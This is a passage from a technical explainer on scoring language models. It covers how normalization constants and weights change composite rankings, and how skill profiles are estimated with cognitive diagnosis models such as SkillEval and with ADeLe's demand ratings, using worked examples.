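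| Constant | Claude's match | Gemini's match | Skills in which both models reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.407 | **0.409** | Instruction following |
| 0.2 | **0.711** | 0.709 | Instruction following, summarization |
| 0.3 | 0.905 | **0.912** | Instruction following, summarization, tool use |

Claude is ahead of Gemini only when the formula's constant is between about 0.195 and 0.292. Okamoto and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 1.0, and only 0.2 is in that range. At 0.1, Gemini is ahead because its leads in logic and summarization together outweigh Claude's lead in tool use. At 0.2, summarization no longer separates the two models, and Claude's lead in tool use is larger than Gemini's in logic. At 0.3, only logic separates them, so Gemini is ahead again. From 0.5 upwards, they tie.

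Claude's match is only 0.002 higher than Gemini's, a negligible difference in quality, but when cost does not count, Topaz gives the step to Claude, whose input tokens cost two and a half times as much. Topaz's generated explanation for the choice is Claude's "superior logical reasoning and tool-use capabilities", although Gemini has the higher logic score in the profiles. With a plain weighted average of the skill scores, without the constant or caps, Gemini would score higher, by 0.979 to 0.973.

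The constant also affects easier steps. With c at 0.5 and the printed costs, a constant of 0.1 would move ticket classification from Mistral to Gemini, and a constant of 0.3 would move the knowledge base search from Gemini to Mistral.

Okamoto and colleagues say they wanted the smallest constant that separated the models meaningfully without letting more than one model reach a perfect match on any task. But at 0.2, all five models have a perfect match on two of the six tasks, ticket classification and the escalation summary. At 0.1, no model has a perfect match on any task, so 0.1 seems to fit the stated rule better, unless the differences between models at that value were too small to be "meaningful", a term the paper does not define.

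Okamoto and colleagues preferred tuning by hand because they found it more auditable and transparent than learned normalization, in which a computer fits the scaling to data. Hand tuning does make the formula easier to check, since anyone with a calculator can change one constant and see Claude lose its lead, whereas a fitted scaling with many parameters could hide the same weakness. But a constant that is easy to inspect can still be wrong. They tuned theirs to make the models differ, even though two models that do a step equally well should get the same match score. To find the right value, they would need to know how well the models do on real tickets and whether higher match scores go with better work.

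### Scales that do not depend on the zero

Several methods avoid the trouble with ratings, each at some cost. One measures every score between two reference scores. During the development of a language model called Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers calculated

z = (s − f) / (h − f)

where s is the model's score, f is a lower reference and h an upper one. A rating of 1281 between references of 1081 and 1481 gives 0.5, and adding 1000 to all three changes nothing. The Beam developers did not cut off values outside the range, so a model that beat the upper reference scored above 1. As they built stronger models, they raised the upper reference, and their combined scores are comparable only when the references are the same.

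Artificial Analysis fixes the references in advance. Its Intelligence Index includes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects that gives each model an Elo rating. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the rating of GPT-5.5, at medium effort, to 1000. To convert ratings to scores, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2000 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 therefore scores 0.25, and a lead of 100 rating points adds 0.05 to a model's score. Because the benchmark has a weight of 15%, this lead adds 0.75 points on the index. The values 500 and 2000 are as arbitrary as Arena's 1000, but they are public. Artificial Analysis also freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, so later releases do not shift older scores. It may still change the references as models improve.

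Z-scores can be calculated without choosing reference points. *ScoringBench* (2026), which tests models that make predictions from tables of data, takes a model's score on a dataset and subtracts the average score of all the models. It then divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the models' scores spread. Adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the z-scores, because the subtraction removes it.

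The drawback of z-scores is that they give every benchmark the same spread. If three models score 95, 96 and 97 on one exam and 30, 60 and 90 on another, each model gets the same z-score on both. One point on the nearly solved exam then counts as much as 30 points on the other. A model's z-score also depends on which other models are in the group, which is awkward for Topaz, with three strong models and two weak ones.

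Ranks ignore the size of the gaps altogether. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting, uses the average win rate, the share of rivals that a model beats on a typical task. With M models, it equals

1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

so a model that ranks second of five on average has a win rate of 0.75. *fev-bench* shows that average ranks, average win rates and Bradley-Terry scores all put the models in the same order. No change of scale can affect that order, but a lead of one rating point counts as much as a lead of 200. There is also an opening for manipulation. As *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) explains, if a developer trains a model specifically for one benchmark and it overtakes a rival there, the rival's win rate falls even though its own score is the same as before.

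A more natural conversion for Arena's ratings is the expected share of votes against a named opponent. Against the chat model rated 1481, Llama would win about 25% of the votes, Mistral about 30%, and an equally strong model 50%. The rating scale's arbitrary zero cancels out, and a developer can understand the result without knowing about Elo. But a share of votes is still a different kind of quantity from the percentage of exam questions answered correctly, so averaging the two remains a matter of judgement.

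### Testing a ranking against other choices

Statisticians who combine many indicators into an index, for instance to rank countries, have long faced the same decisions, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a standard guide to them. They usually check their choices with a sensitivity analysis, in which they recompute the index under many defensible settings and see which results change. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), for example, tests its rankings with seven ways of putting indicators on a common scale, including z-scores and percentile ranks, and with a rule that compares pillar scores in pairs.

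The choice of weights can affect some parts of a ranking much more than others. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of the resources available for the world's languages, recomputed its scores with 1,000 randomly drawn sets of weights. The ranking hardly changed among the 194 languages that scored above 50, but among the 518 that scored between 10 and 20, the typical language's rank varied by 244 places, even with the most extreme 10% of draws excluded. For these 518 languages, the correlation between the default ranking and one with equal weights was only 0.22, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

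The weights given to benchmarks can change which language model ranks first. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks and covered 4,576 models. When the benchmarks had random instead of equal weights, a different model came first 38% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st in mathematics. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and a reasoning test called BBH, ranked the models almost identically, so an equal-weight average in effect counted the same thing twice.

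Other rankings change little when the weights change. *StoreBench* (2026) has AI agents run an online shop and combines their scores for business results, reliability and continuity. Of seven models, the first four and the last kept their places under three sets of weights. With more weight on reliability, only GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash swapped places, and their scores had been only 0.014 apart. A leaderboard with thousands of entries has many more near-ties at the top than one with seven, which probably explains much of the difference from Sha and Zhao's result.

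*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how far models adapt their tone of certainty to a prompt, reports such a test well. Its combined score contains four constants that the researchers set by judgement, as Okamoto and colleagues did with theirs. The researchers recalculated the ranking under other rules and listed the results that held under every rule: which models were in the top four, which two came last, and the positions of two models in between. All the rules that combined the same measures agreed with the published order on roughly nine out of ten pairs of models.

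A similar statement for Topaz could say that the three expensive models beat the two cheap ones in technical diagnosis at every constant small enough to separate them, but that the choice between Claude and Gemini depends on the constant. A developer could reasonably choose between those two on price.

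## How are skills estimated from answers to individual questions?

Answers to individual questions hold information that the benchmark totals used by Topaz leave out. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions on combinations and arrangements in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, but only 49.1% of those on applying trigonometry to geometric figures.

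Answers to individual questions can also show differences between models with similar overall scores. Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, compared GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 12 benchmarks. Their overall accuracies were within 0.4% of one another, but Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

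The simplest method is to label each question with the skills it needs and calculate the percentage of correct answers for each skill. This works poorly when a question needs several skills, because a wrong answer counts against all of them, even if the model lacks only one. Teachers have the same problem with students' tests, and education statisticians developed cognitive diagnosis models to deal with it.

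### How a cognitive diagnosis model works

A cognitive diagnosis model needs a Q-matrix, a table of ones and zeros that records which items need which skills. Suppose a language model takes a test of three items:

| Item | Algebra | Geometry | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve an equation | 1 | 0 | Right |
| Find an angle | 0 | 1 | Wrong |
| Find a triangle's side from its area | 1 | 1 | Wrong |

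The model scores 50% in algebra and 0% in geometry by simple percentages. But it solved the only item that needs algebra alone, and a lack of geometry skill would explain both of its mistakes.

DINA, one of the best-known cognitive diagnosis models, makes this reasoning exact. It assumes that a test-taker either has a skill or lacks it. In the notation of Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, the probability of a right answer is

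P(right) = c^η × g^(1 − η)

where η is 1 if the test-taker has every skill the item needs, and 0 otherwise. So the probability is c for a test-taker with all the skills and g for one who has to guess. With c at 0.9 and g at 0.2 for every item, the four possible profiles would produce the observed answers with these probabilities:

| Skills the model has | Equation right | Angle wrong | Triangle wrong | All three |
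|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| Geometry only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

If the four profiles were equally likely before the test, the probability that the model has the algebra skill is now (0.576 + 0.009) / 0.729, or about 80%.

This result depends heavily on the Q-matrix. Suppose its creator overlooked the geometry in the triangle item and marked the item as needing only algebra. The same three answers would then make "neither" the most probable profile, and the probability of algebra would fall to 36%.

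The design of a test can make some skill profiles impossible to tell apart, as *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) explains. Without the angle item, for example, nobody could tell a model with neither skill from a model with only geometry, because both would have to guess on the other two items.

### SkillEval: 100 skills from 9,523 items

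*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 3,811 language models, using about 36 million marked answers to 9,523 items. The items come from the benchmarks MATH, GPQA, BBH, MuSR and IFEval. BBH, a varied set of reasoning puzzles, supplies 5,761 of them. MuSR contains questions about stories, such as who committed a crime, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. The model that did best on the training items was calme-3.2-instruct-78b, an open model, so the results do not cover this year's leading systems.

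The profiler, GPT-4o-mini, read each question without its solution and named two to four skills. Its instructions were to use phrases of five to ten words, such as "factoring higher degree polynomials over integers", and to avoid labels as general as "logical reasoning". This produced 13,276 different phrases. Another program turned each phrase into a list of 768 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings had similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then merged the nearest groups until 100 were left, and each group became a skill. The Q-matrix has a 1 for a question and a skill if at least one of the question's phrases fell into that skill's group. On average, each question has 1.5 skills.

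The merging produced some odd groups. The skill "Quadratic Formula" covers 451 items, including one that asks for the domain of f(x) = √(√(x² − 16) − 3), which can be found without the quadratic formula. "Truthfulness of Nested Statements" covers 1,880 items, a fifth of the collection. Puzzles about who is lying fit that name, but the group also contains questions about what caused an event. Meanwhile, 36% of the skills have fewer than ten items.

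To estimate the skills, Arda and colleagues adapted a neural cognitive diagnosis model that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cognitive Diagnosis for Intelligent Education Systems*, designed for students. Instead of a yes or no, it gives each test-taker a mastery between 0 and 1 in every skill. The response formula is

P(right) = sigmoid(f(α × (θ − d) × q))

Here θ is the language model's list of 100 masteries, d is the item's list of difficulties, one per skill, and q is the item's row in the Q-matrix. Multiplying by q skill by skill sets θ − d to zero for every skill the item does not need. The item's discrimination, α, is between 0 and 1 and measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A small neural network, f, turns the 100 results into one number, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns that number into a probability.

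In the three-item test, suppose a model has a mastery of 0.8 in algebra and 0.3 in geometry. Let every α be 0.9, and let f multiply the sum of its inputs by 5.

- **Equation:** with an algebra difficulty of 0.5, the probability of a right answer is sigmoid(5 × 0.9 × 0.3), or 79%.
- **Angle:** with a geometry difficulty of 0.5, it is sigmoid(5 × 0.9 × −0.2), or 29%.
- **Triangle:** with difficulties of 0.5 in algebra and 0.6 in geometry, the model's strength and weakness cancel out, and the probability is 50%.

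SkillEval's actual f is a trained network, so it doesn't have to treat skills as interchangeable in this way. On one BBH item about trading books, models that had mastered both required skills were right 74% of the time, and models that had mastered only one were right 22% or 33% of the time, much as in DINA. But on an IFEval item, models that had mastered only the word-count skill were right 97% of the time.

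Training adjusts the masteries, the network and the item parameters together until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded answers. If a model fails the triangle item, training lowers its mastery in both skills, but right answers on other algebra items raise its algebra mastery again. The weights in f cannot be negative, so a higher mastery never lowers the predicted chance of success. SkillEval derives difficulty and discrimination from the text of the question, so it can make predictions for questions that no model has answered.

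A mastery value has meaning only relative to the difficulty of the items, so 0.7 does not mean 70% right answers. A model with 0.7 in dice problems and 0.6 in divisibility may still get a larger share of the divisibility items right if those items are easier.

### Why the skills stay the same between training runs

Item response theory is an older family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together. Some versions estimate several unnamed abilities for each test-taker, and these numbers have no fixed meaning. Suppose a language model has the abilities (2, 1), an item has the weights (1, 3), and the prediction depends on 2 × 1 + 1 × 3, which is 5. Rotating both pairs by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2) and (−3, 1). The sum is still 5, and applying the same rotation to all models and items would leave every prediction unchanged. But the model's first ability has changed from 2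 to −1. Both solutions fit the data equally well, so the one a training run reaches depends on its random starting values.

A fixed Q-matrix prevents this. The zero in the equation item's row means that the item can depend only on algebra, whereas after a rotation it would generally depend on a mixture of both abilities.

Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval five times from different random starting values. For each skill, they correlated the models' masteries in one run with those in another, and the average correlation was 0.96. For IRTNet, a neural method with unnamed abilities, it was about 0. Rotating IRTNet's results from one run to match another as closely as possible raised the correlation to 0.43 with 232 abilities and 0.10 with 1,024, so differences in rotation explain only part of the disagreement between runs.

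The 0.96 shows that a SkillEval score depends little on random variation between training runs. It doesn't show that the skills are the right ones, because all five runs used the same Q-matrix, with the same mistakes. If someone sorted the items by the first letter of the question and called one of the groups "algebra", the fixed columns would still tie each score to the same items in every run.

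### Checking the Q-matrix

Checking the Q-matrix requires evidence from outside it. Arda and colleagues asked three people with master's degrees in engineering whether answering a question required the skill assigned to it. At least two of the three accepted 652 of 780 assignments (83.6%), and the three agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.715, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

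That is a decent result for automatic labels, but it covers only one kind of error. The annotators judged whether assigned skills were necessary but did not check for missing ones. A missing skill reversed the conclusion about algebra in the three-item test. The sample also contained at most ten items per skill. "Truthfulness of Nested Statements" accounts for about 13% of the ones in the Q-matrix but only about 1% of the pairs the annotators saw, so the acceptance rate for the whole matrix could be higher or lower than the sample's.

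The profiler's labels also vary. Arda and colleagues had it label 2,470 mathematics and science items again. Labels from two runs with the same prompt and questions had a word overlap of 0.73, where 1 means identical wording. When the researchers also gave the profiler the solutions, the overlap with its question-only labels fell to 0.37. Another language model compared the two kinds of labels and showed no overall preference. Merging similar phrases into one skill must remove some of this variation, but nobody has measured how much, because the study did not rebuild the Q-matrix from new labels and compare the resulting profiles.

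*Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification Models in Small Sample Contexts* (2021) notes that even experts often get Q-matrix entries wrong, which makes test-takers' classifications less accurate.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, ran a harder test with a similar neural model, 41 language models and 35 mathematical skills. Experts reviewed the full skill list and spot-checked 10% of the item labels. The researchers then estimated each skill separately from three benchmarks to test whether different questions ranked the models similarly. The rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks was above 0.5 for 14 of the 19 skills that had more than ten items in each benchmark. This is better evidence than retraining on the same items, although a model that is good at mathematics in general would do well on all three benchmarks even if the skill labels were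 poor. The researchers also found that results were unreliable for skills with fewer than ten items, and over a third of SkillEval's skills have that few.

Models' answers can also reveal a doubtful label. Liu and colleagues started from a Q-matrix that assigned one of 28 skills to each of 903 hard MATH items. Their program changed an entry when the answers of 2,765 language models fitted the new version well enough to outweigh the original. One item asks for the shortest distance from the origin to a curve. The program kept its original skill, "Range of Functions", and added "Solve Equations", which the solution does involve. It moved another item, about two quadratic equations with a common root, from complex numbers to "Solve Equations" and "Range of Functions". The first new label makes sense, but the second is hard to connect with the question. Patterns of right and wrong answers can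 show that items have something in common, but not what to call it.

Even with the revised Q-matrix, a model with all the skills an item needed had, on average, only a 53% chance of answering it correctly, compared with 15% for a model without them. The items are very hard, but success on them evidently also depends heavily on factors other than the 28 yes-or-no skills.

*Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), a physics test for students, combines both kinds of evidence. Experts drew up the Q-matrix, and the team then used DINA to identify possible changes from the students' answers. They made a change only if all three coders agreed, and changed 20 of 754 entries. Reviewing all 952,300 SkillEval entries this way would be a huge job, but the software could pick out the most doubtful ones for people to read.

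### Predicting answers and profiling new models

If the skills are useful, they should help to predict answers to new questions. Arda and colleagues held back a fifth of the items during training and measured the predictions by AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 50, SkillEval reached 72.2 and the best version of IRTNet reached 75.4. Having named skills makes SkillEval's predictions less accurate because it can use only the skills in the item's row, while IRTNet can use all its abilities for every item.

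SkillEval predicted models' scores on whole benchmarks better than IRTNet did. Its average predictions had correlations with the actual scores of 0.977 on MATH and 0.966 on IFEval, compared with 0.852 and 0.718 for IRTNet.

However, prediction is a weak test of the list of skills. The researchers tried seven list sizes, from 50 skills to 500, and the AUC stayed between 71.6 and 72.1. They chose 100 as a compromise between performance and readability. Splitting a skill into several parts has little effect on how well answers are predicted, so we cannot use the predictions to determine where one skill ends and another begins.

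The predictions also failed on new benchmarks. When Arda and colleagues left MuSR and IFEval out of the training, the AUC on their items was 46.9, slightly worse than guessing. Leaving them out meant that fifteen skills had no training items, but this cannot fully explain the failure, because most IFEval items needed only skills that did have some.

For a new language model, SkillEval keeps the network and the item parameters fixed and estimates only the 100 masteries. It starts from the average profile of earlier models. At each step it picks the unused item with the highest value of

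p × (1 − p) × number of skills

where p is the predicted probability of a right answer. The value is highest for items that need several skills and that the model is about equally likely to get right or wrong. After each answer, the software updates the whole profile, including skills that the item did not test, because it knows from earlier models which skills tend to go together.

A developer can estimate a new model's benchmark scores from very few questions. In a test with 200 new models, predicting scores from the average profile alone gave a mean error of 9.5 percentage points. Adding each model's answers to 20 selected questions reduced the error to 6.1 points, the same as adding its answers to 100 random questions. Using all 7,618 available answers reduced it to 4.2 points.

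Estimating the skill profile takes far more answers. After 20 chosen answers, the skill estimates correlated on average only 0.42 with estimates based on all the answers, and after 500 answers the correlation was still only 0.66. Twenty questions cannot cover 100 skills, so most of such an early profile is based on what was typical of other models.

### Three designs without a diagnosis model

EvalTree, Skill-Slices (the method of Moayeri and colleagues) and BELLA also start from individual questions, but they don't fit a formula for how skills produce an answer.

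| Method | What the labelling model works from | Skills per item | Score for a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillEval | The question | Several | Mastery estimated from all answers |
| EvalTree | The question and a solution | One | Percentage right, at several levels of detail |
| Skill-Slices | A step-by-step solution that it writes itself | Several | Percentage right |
| BELLA | Each tested model's answer and a reference solution | Several | Share of relevant items on which the model showed the skill |

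To build **EvalTree**'s hierarchy, a language model describes the skill behind each item in one phrase. A clustering algorithm groups items with similar phrases, then keeps dividing the groups until it reaches single items. The language model then names the groups from the bottom up. EvalTree counts a group as a weakness if the percentage right is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. With a threshold of 50%, for example, 14 right answers out of 40 would count, because a model that was right half the time would score that low only 4% of the time. Seven out of 20 is also 35% but would not count, because the chance of scoring that low is 13%.

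EvalTree reports a broad group of questions as a weakness only if all its sizeable subgroups are weak too. If a model fails at abstract algebra but can add and multiply, EvalTree therefore doesn't list "algebra" as a weakness. The method tests many groups without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the weaknesses it finds will be due to chance.

To test whether the results were useful for training, Zeng and colleagues generated extra mathematics problems aimed at the weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B. Training on these problems raised the model's accuracy on MATH two and a half times as much as training on problems aimed at mathematical reasoning in general. They also applied EvalTree to votes from Chatbot Arena. In a group of requests about ethical and inclusive communication, two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked far above GPT-4. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters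 tended to prefer models that complied to models that refused. GPT-4 ranked low there because of the voters' preferences, not because it lacked a skill. This is a problem for any profile that turns Arena votes into skill scores, as Topaz's does.

**Skill-Slices** gets its labels from worked solutions. GPT-4o solved about 46,000 items step by step and named the skill used in each step, from the general ("visual recognition") to the specific ("treble clef recognition"). Skill-Slices relies less on clustering than SkillEval does, using it only to merge near-duplicates such as "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation". This left 332 skills with at least 100 items each.

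To check the labels, Moayeri and colleagues mixed them with unrelated skills and asked three other language models which were relevant. The models accepted 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels, and people accepted 95.7% in a smaller sample. The rate was about the same for questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, so a model can apparently label questions it cannot solve. These figures are higher than SkillEval's 83.6%, but the two studies used different questions and instructions, and SkillEval's annotators judged merged skills instead of the original labels.

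A model's percentage for a skill can be low only because the items that involve that skill also need another one, a problem that cognitive diagnosis models were designed to avoid. Moayeri and colleagues therefore turned single steps of the solutions into separate questions, such as which notes appear in a piece of sheet music. They asked each question five times and counted how often a model's answers contradicted each other. Contradictions were more common in skills with low percentages (a correlation of −0.675), which supports the percentages. However, consistent answers do not show that a model has a skill, since it can give the same wrong answer five times.

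**BELLA** examines individual answers most closely, using a second language model, the critic, to judge them. If a model sets up the right equation for the triangle item but uses the wrong formula for the area, the critic can credit it with algebra and record geometry as missing. SkillEval would have to infer this from other items. BELLA's approach requires one call to the critic for every answer, which would mean 36 million calls for SkillEval's data, whereas labelling the questions takes 9,523. The critic also depends on the working shown in an answer, and an answer without any gives little evidence of the skills behind it.

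Okamoto and colleagues report no experiments with BELLA. They propose building profiles from all but one of a set of financial benchmarks and testing them on the one left out. They say that the critic's accuracy and the stability of the skill list, among other things, still need to be measured.

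## How do ratings of each question's difficulty yield a profile?

SkillEval's Q-matrix shows only whether a question needs a skill, while ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) rates how much of it the question needs. A language model reads each question and rates its demand for each of 18 abilities, using scales that researchers described in words. A tested model's score for an ability is roughly the level of demand for that ability at which it gets half the questions right.

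Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced the method in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They published the paper in *Nature* in 2026 under the same title, with a long supplement of further tests.

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. A third of the items come from MMLU-Pro, according to the task counts in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. The rest include olympiad mathematics, chemistry, law school admission tests and questions about the order of events. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which GPT-4-level models scored below 75%. They removed items that GPT-4o classified as wrong, subjective or ambiguous. They also removed about 12% of the remaining items because two models' grades did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right.

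### Eighteen scales

Eleven scales cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover other sources of difficulty. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question, or one like it, has appeared before. Volume is how long a competent person would need to answer the question. For example, ten easy sums in one question take more time than one sum but need no more mathematical ability. A separate figure, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

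Each scale has a rubric that describes levels 0 to 5 and gives three example tasks for each. This is the outline of the rubric for knowledge of the natural sciences:

| Level | Knowledge the question needs | People who could answer (rule of thumb) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Everyone |
| 1 | Elementary school | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | Middle school | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | High school | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | Undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 |
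| 5 | Graduate or beyond | 1 in 10,000 |

The last column is meant to apply to all 18 scales, so that reaching a 4 in logic is as rare as reaching a 4 in chemistry. Topaz's scores have no such common unit.

GPT-4o rated one item against one rubric per prompt, with instructions to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. It produced 289,944 ratings. For example, one item involves finding the length of a picture, originally 4 cm wide and 6 cm long, after it is enlarged to a width of 10 cm. GPT-4o rated this item 2 for knowledge of formal sciences.

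### Do people agree with the ratings?

Five of the paper's authors rated 900 item-and-scale pairs, 50 for each scale, with three raters per pair. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones. Researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 and was lowest, at 0.70, for social sciences. The raters then discussed the larger disagreements and settled on a consensus rating for each pair. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 and was lowest, at 0.75, for applied sciences.

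These figures allow for more disagreement than they seem to. Two raters could differ by one level, the difference between high school and undergraduate science, on every item and still score 0.83. Random ratings on a six-level scale have a variance of about 2.92, and two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.5/2.92.

Some ratings were much further apart. The human raters gave a question about the results of fertilization a 0 for applied sciences, while GPT-4o gave it a 4, perhaps because the humans counted the topic as natural science. The human raters were also involved in the project, so the test does not show how outsiders would read the rubrics. They attributed some of their inconsistencies to tiredness and to questions beyond their expertise.

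The ratings do not depend much on which model does the rating, as long as it is a capable one. Zhou and colleagues tried two other models in place of GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3's ratings agreed with the human consensus at 0.83, and those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B agreed at 0.74. Shuffling the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions also changed GPT-4o's ratings little, with an agreement of 0.92 between the old and new ratings.

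### From ratings to an ability score

To score a model on logical reasoning, Zhou and colleagues group the items by their logic rating and keep only those with no higher rating on another scale. For example, they exclude an item rated 4 for logic and 5 for applied sciences, because a model might fail it for lack of knowledge. They keep items on which logic ties for the highest rating, although the project page describes a stricter rule that would exclude them.

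The next step is to calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (d − a)))

Here d is the item's level, k is the steepness of the curve, and a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

Suppose a model gets 70% of the items right at level 3 and 45% at level 4. The formula is easier to solve in log odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), because they fall in a straight line as d rises:

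- At level 3, the log odds are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.847.
- At level 4, they are ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.201.
- They fall by 1.048 per level, which is k.
- They reach zero, where success is 50%, at 3 + 0.847/1.048 = 3.81.

The model's ability in logical reasoning is therefore about 3.8. It should do well on level 2 items, get about half of the items just below level 4 right, and fail most level 5 items.

The real fit uses every level that has items. It also includes an invented data point, a success rate of zero at level 20, which carries half of the total weight. This point hardly affects a steep curve, which is already close to zero at that level, but it pulls down a flat curve.

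Strictly, Zhou and colleagues define ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. For the logistic curve, this is

a + ln(1 + e^(−k × a)) / k

In the example the second term is only 0.02, so the two definitions give almost the same score. They can differ a lot when the success rate changes little from one level to the next. If we leave out the invented point, success rates of 60% at level 3 and 55% at level 4 would put the 50% point at 5.0 but give an area of 6.5. A reader who took 6.5 as the level where the model succeeds half the time would overrate the model.

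Llama 3.1 405B, one of 15 models in the preprint, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on 3,785 items. Zhou and colleagues found that, in general, larger models did better on the knowledge scales, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained most in logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is based on only about 340 items.

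### What moves a score, and what does not

A model's ADeLe score depends only on its own answers and the ratings of the questions, so adding other models cannot change it. By contrast, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index places models on one overall scale, and every score on it can change when Epoch adds new models or benchmarks.

The score also depends less than a percentage does on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of its natural science items right. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5 would lower its accuracy to below 40%. Its success rate at each level would not change, and according to Zhou and colleagues, neither would its ability score of 4.3.

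But changing the items in other ways can move the score. Suppose half of the logic items in the worked example also need level 3 knowledge of law, which belongs to applied sciences, and the model knows little law:

| Logic level | Success without law | Success with law | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| 4 | 65% | 25% | 45% |

With all the items, the model's logic score is 3.8. Without the legal items, the same model would score 4.6. The filter keeps the legal items in the logic calculation because their law rating is never higher than their logic rating. It also excludes those at logic level 4 from the applied sciences calculation, so failures on those items lower the model's logic score but not its knowledge score.

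This is the main weakness of fitting one scale at a time, and it matters most for models with uneven abilities, the ones a profile should help with. A cognitive diagnosis model would use the other answers to infer which skill was missing. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that their filter makes the results depend on how the scales are correlated in the collection. The filter also treats a question rated 5 on every scale the same as one rated 5 for logic and 1 for everything else, although the first is surely harder.

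Limited published evidence suggests that the profiles are stable. Zhou and colleagues removed most of the items with near-duplicate ratings, leaving 6,179, and the profiles barely changed. But both versions of the collection use items from the same 20 benchmarks, so the same combinations of demands occur in both.

### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models. Each was a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, and its inputs were the 18 ratings and unguessability. They compared these with two kinds of predictor that used the question's text instead. One used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other was a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned,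 or trained further, to predict success.

The table gives each method's AUC, the measure used for SkillEval, on which guessing scores 50. The number in brackets is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points. The averages give more weight to stronger models. The last row comes from the supplement, where GPT-4o only rated how difficult each question seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

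| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 83.9 (1.1) | 81.0 (2.2) | 74.7 (3.7) |
| Word embeddings | 80.5 (3.2) | 74.0 (4.7) | 48.0 (11.4) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 84.0 (4.3) | 78.8 (7.5) | 69.2 (12.1) |
| One difficulty rating | 72.9 (0.1) | 70.4 (4.3) | 69.9 (9.0) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model separates right from wrong answers as well as the ratings do, but its predicted success rates are less accurate. The ratings have a clearer advantage on benchmarks that were not in the predictor's training data. SkillEval did slightly worse than guessing in a similar test, but that test used different models and questions.

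On new benchmarks, a predictor that uses a single difficulty rating scores within five points of one that uses the full set. Zhou and colleagues also tested a predictor that uses only five of the scales and unguessability, and it scored 74.2, almost the same as the full set. The ratings are useful, but these results give little reason to prefer 18 scales to five. Zhou and colleagues argue for keeping all 18 because the most useful scales differ between model families and might differ again on other benchmarks.

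None of the predictors in the table uses the ability scores. Each learns directly from a model's right and wrong answers, so its success supports the ratings more than the profile. The supplement has a more direct test of the profile, which needs no training. For each scale it calculates

1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

where a is the model's ability and d is the item's rating. An ability two levels below the demand gives 12%, and one two levels above gives 88%. The method then averages the 18 results and the chance of guessing right, using a kind of mean that gives low values extra influence.

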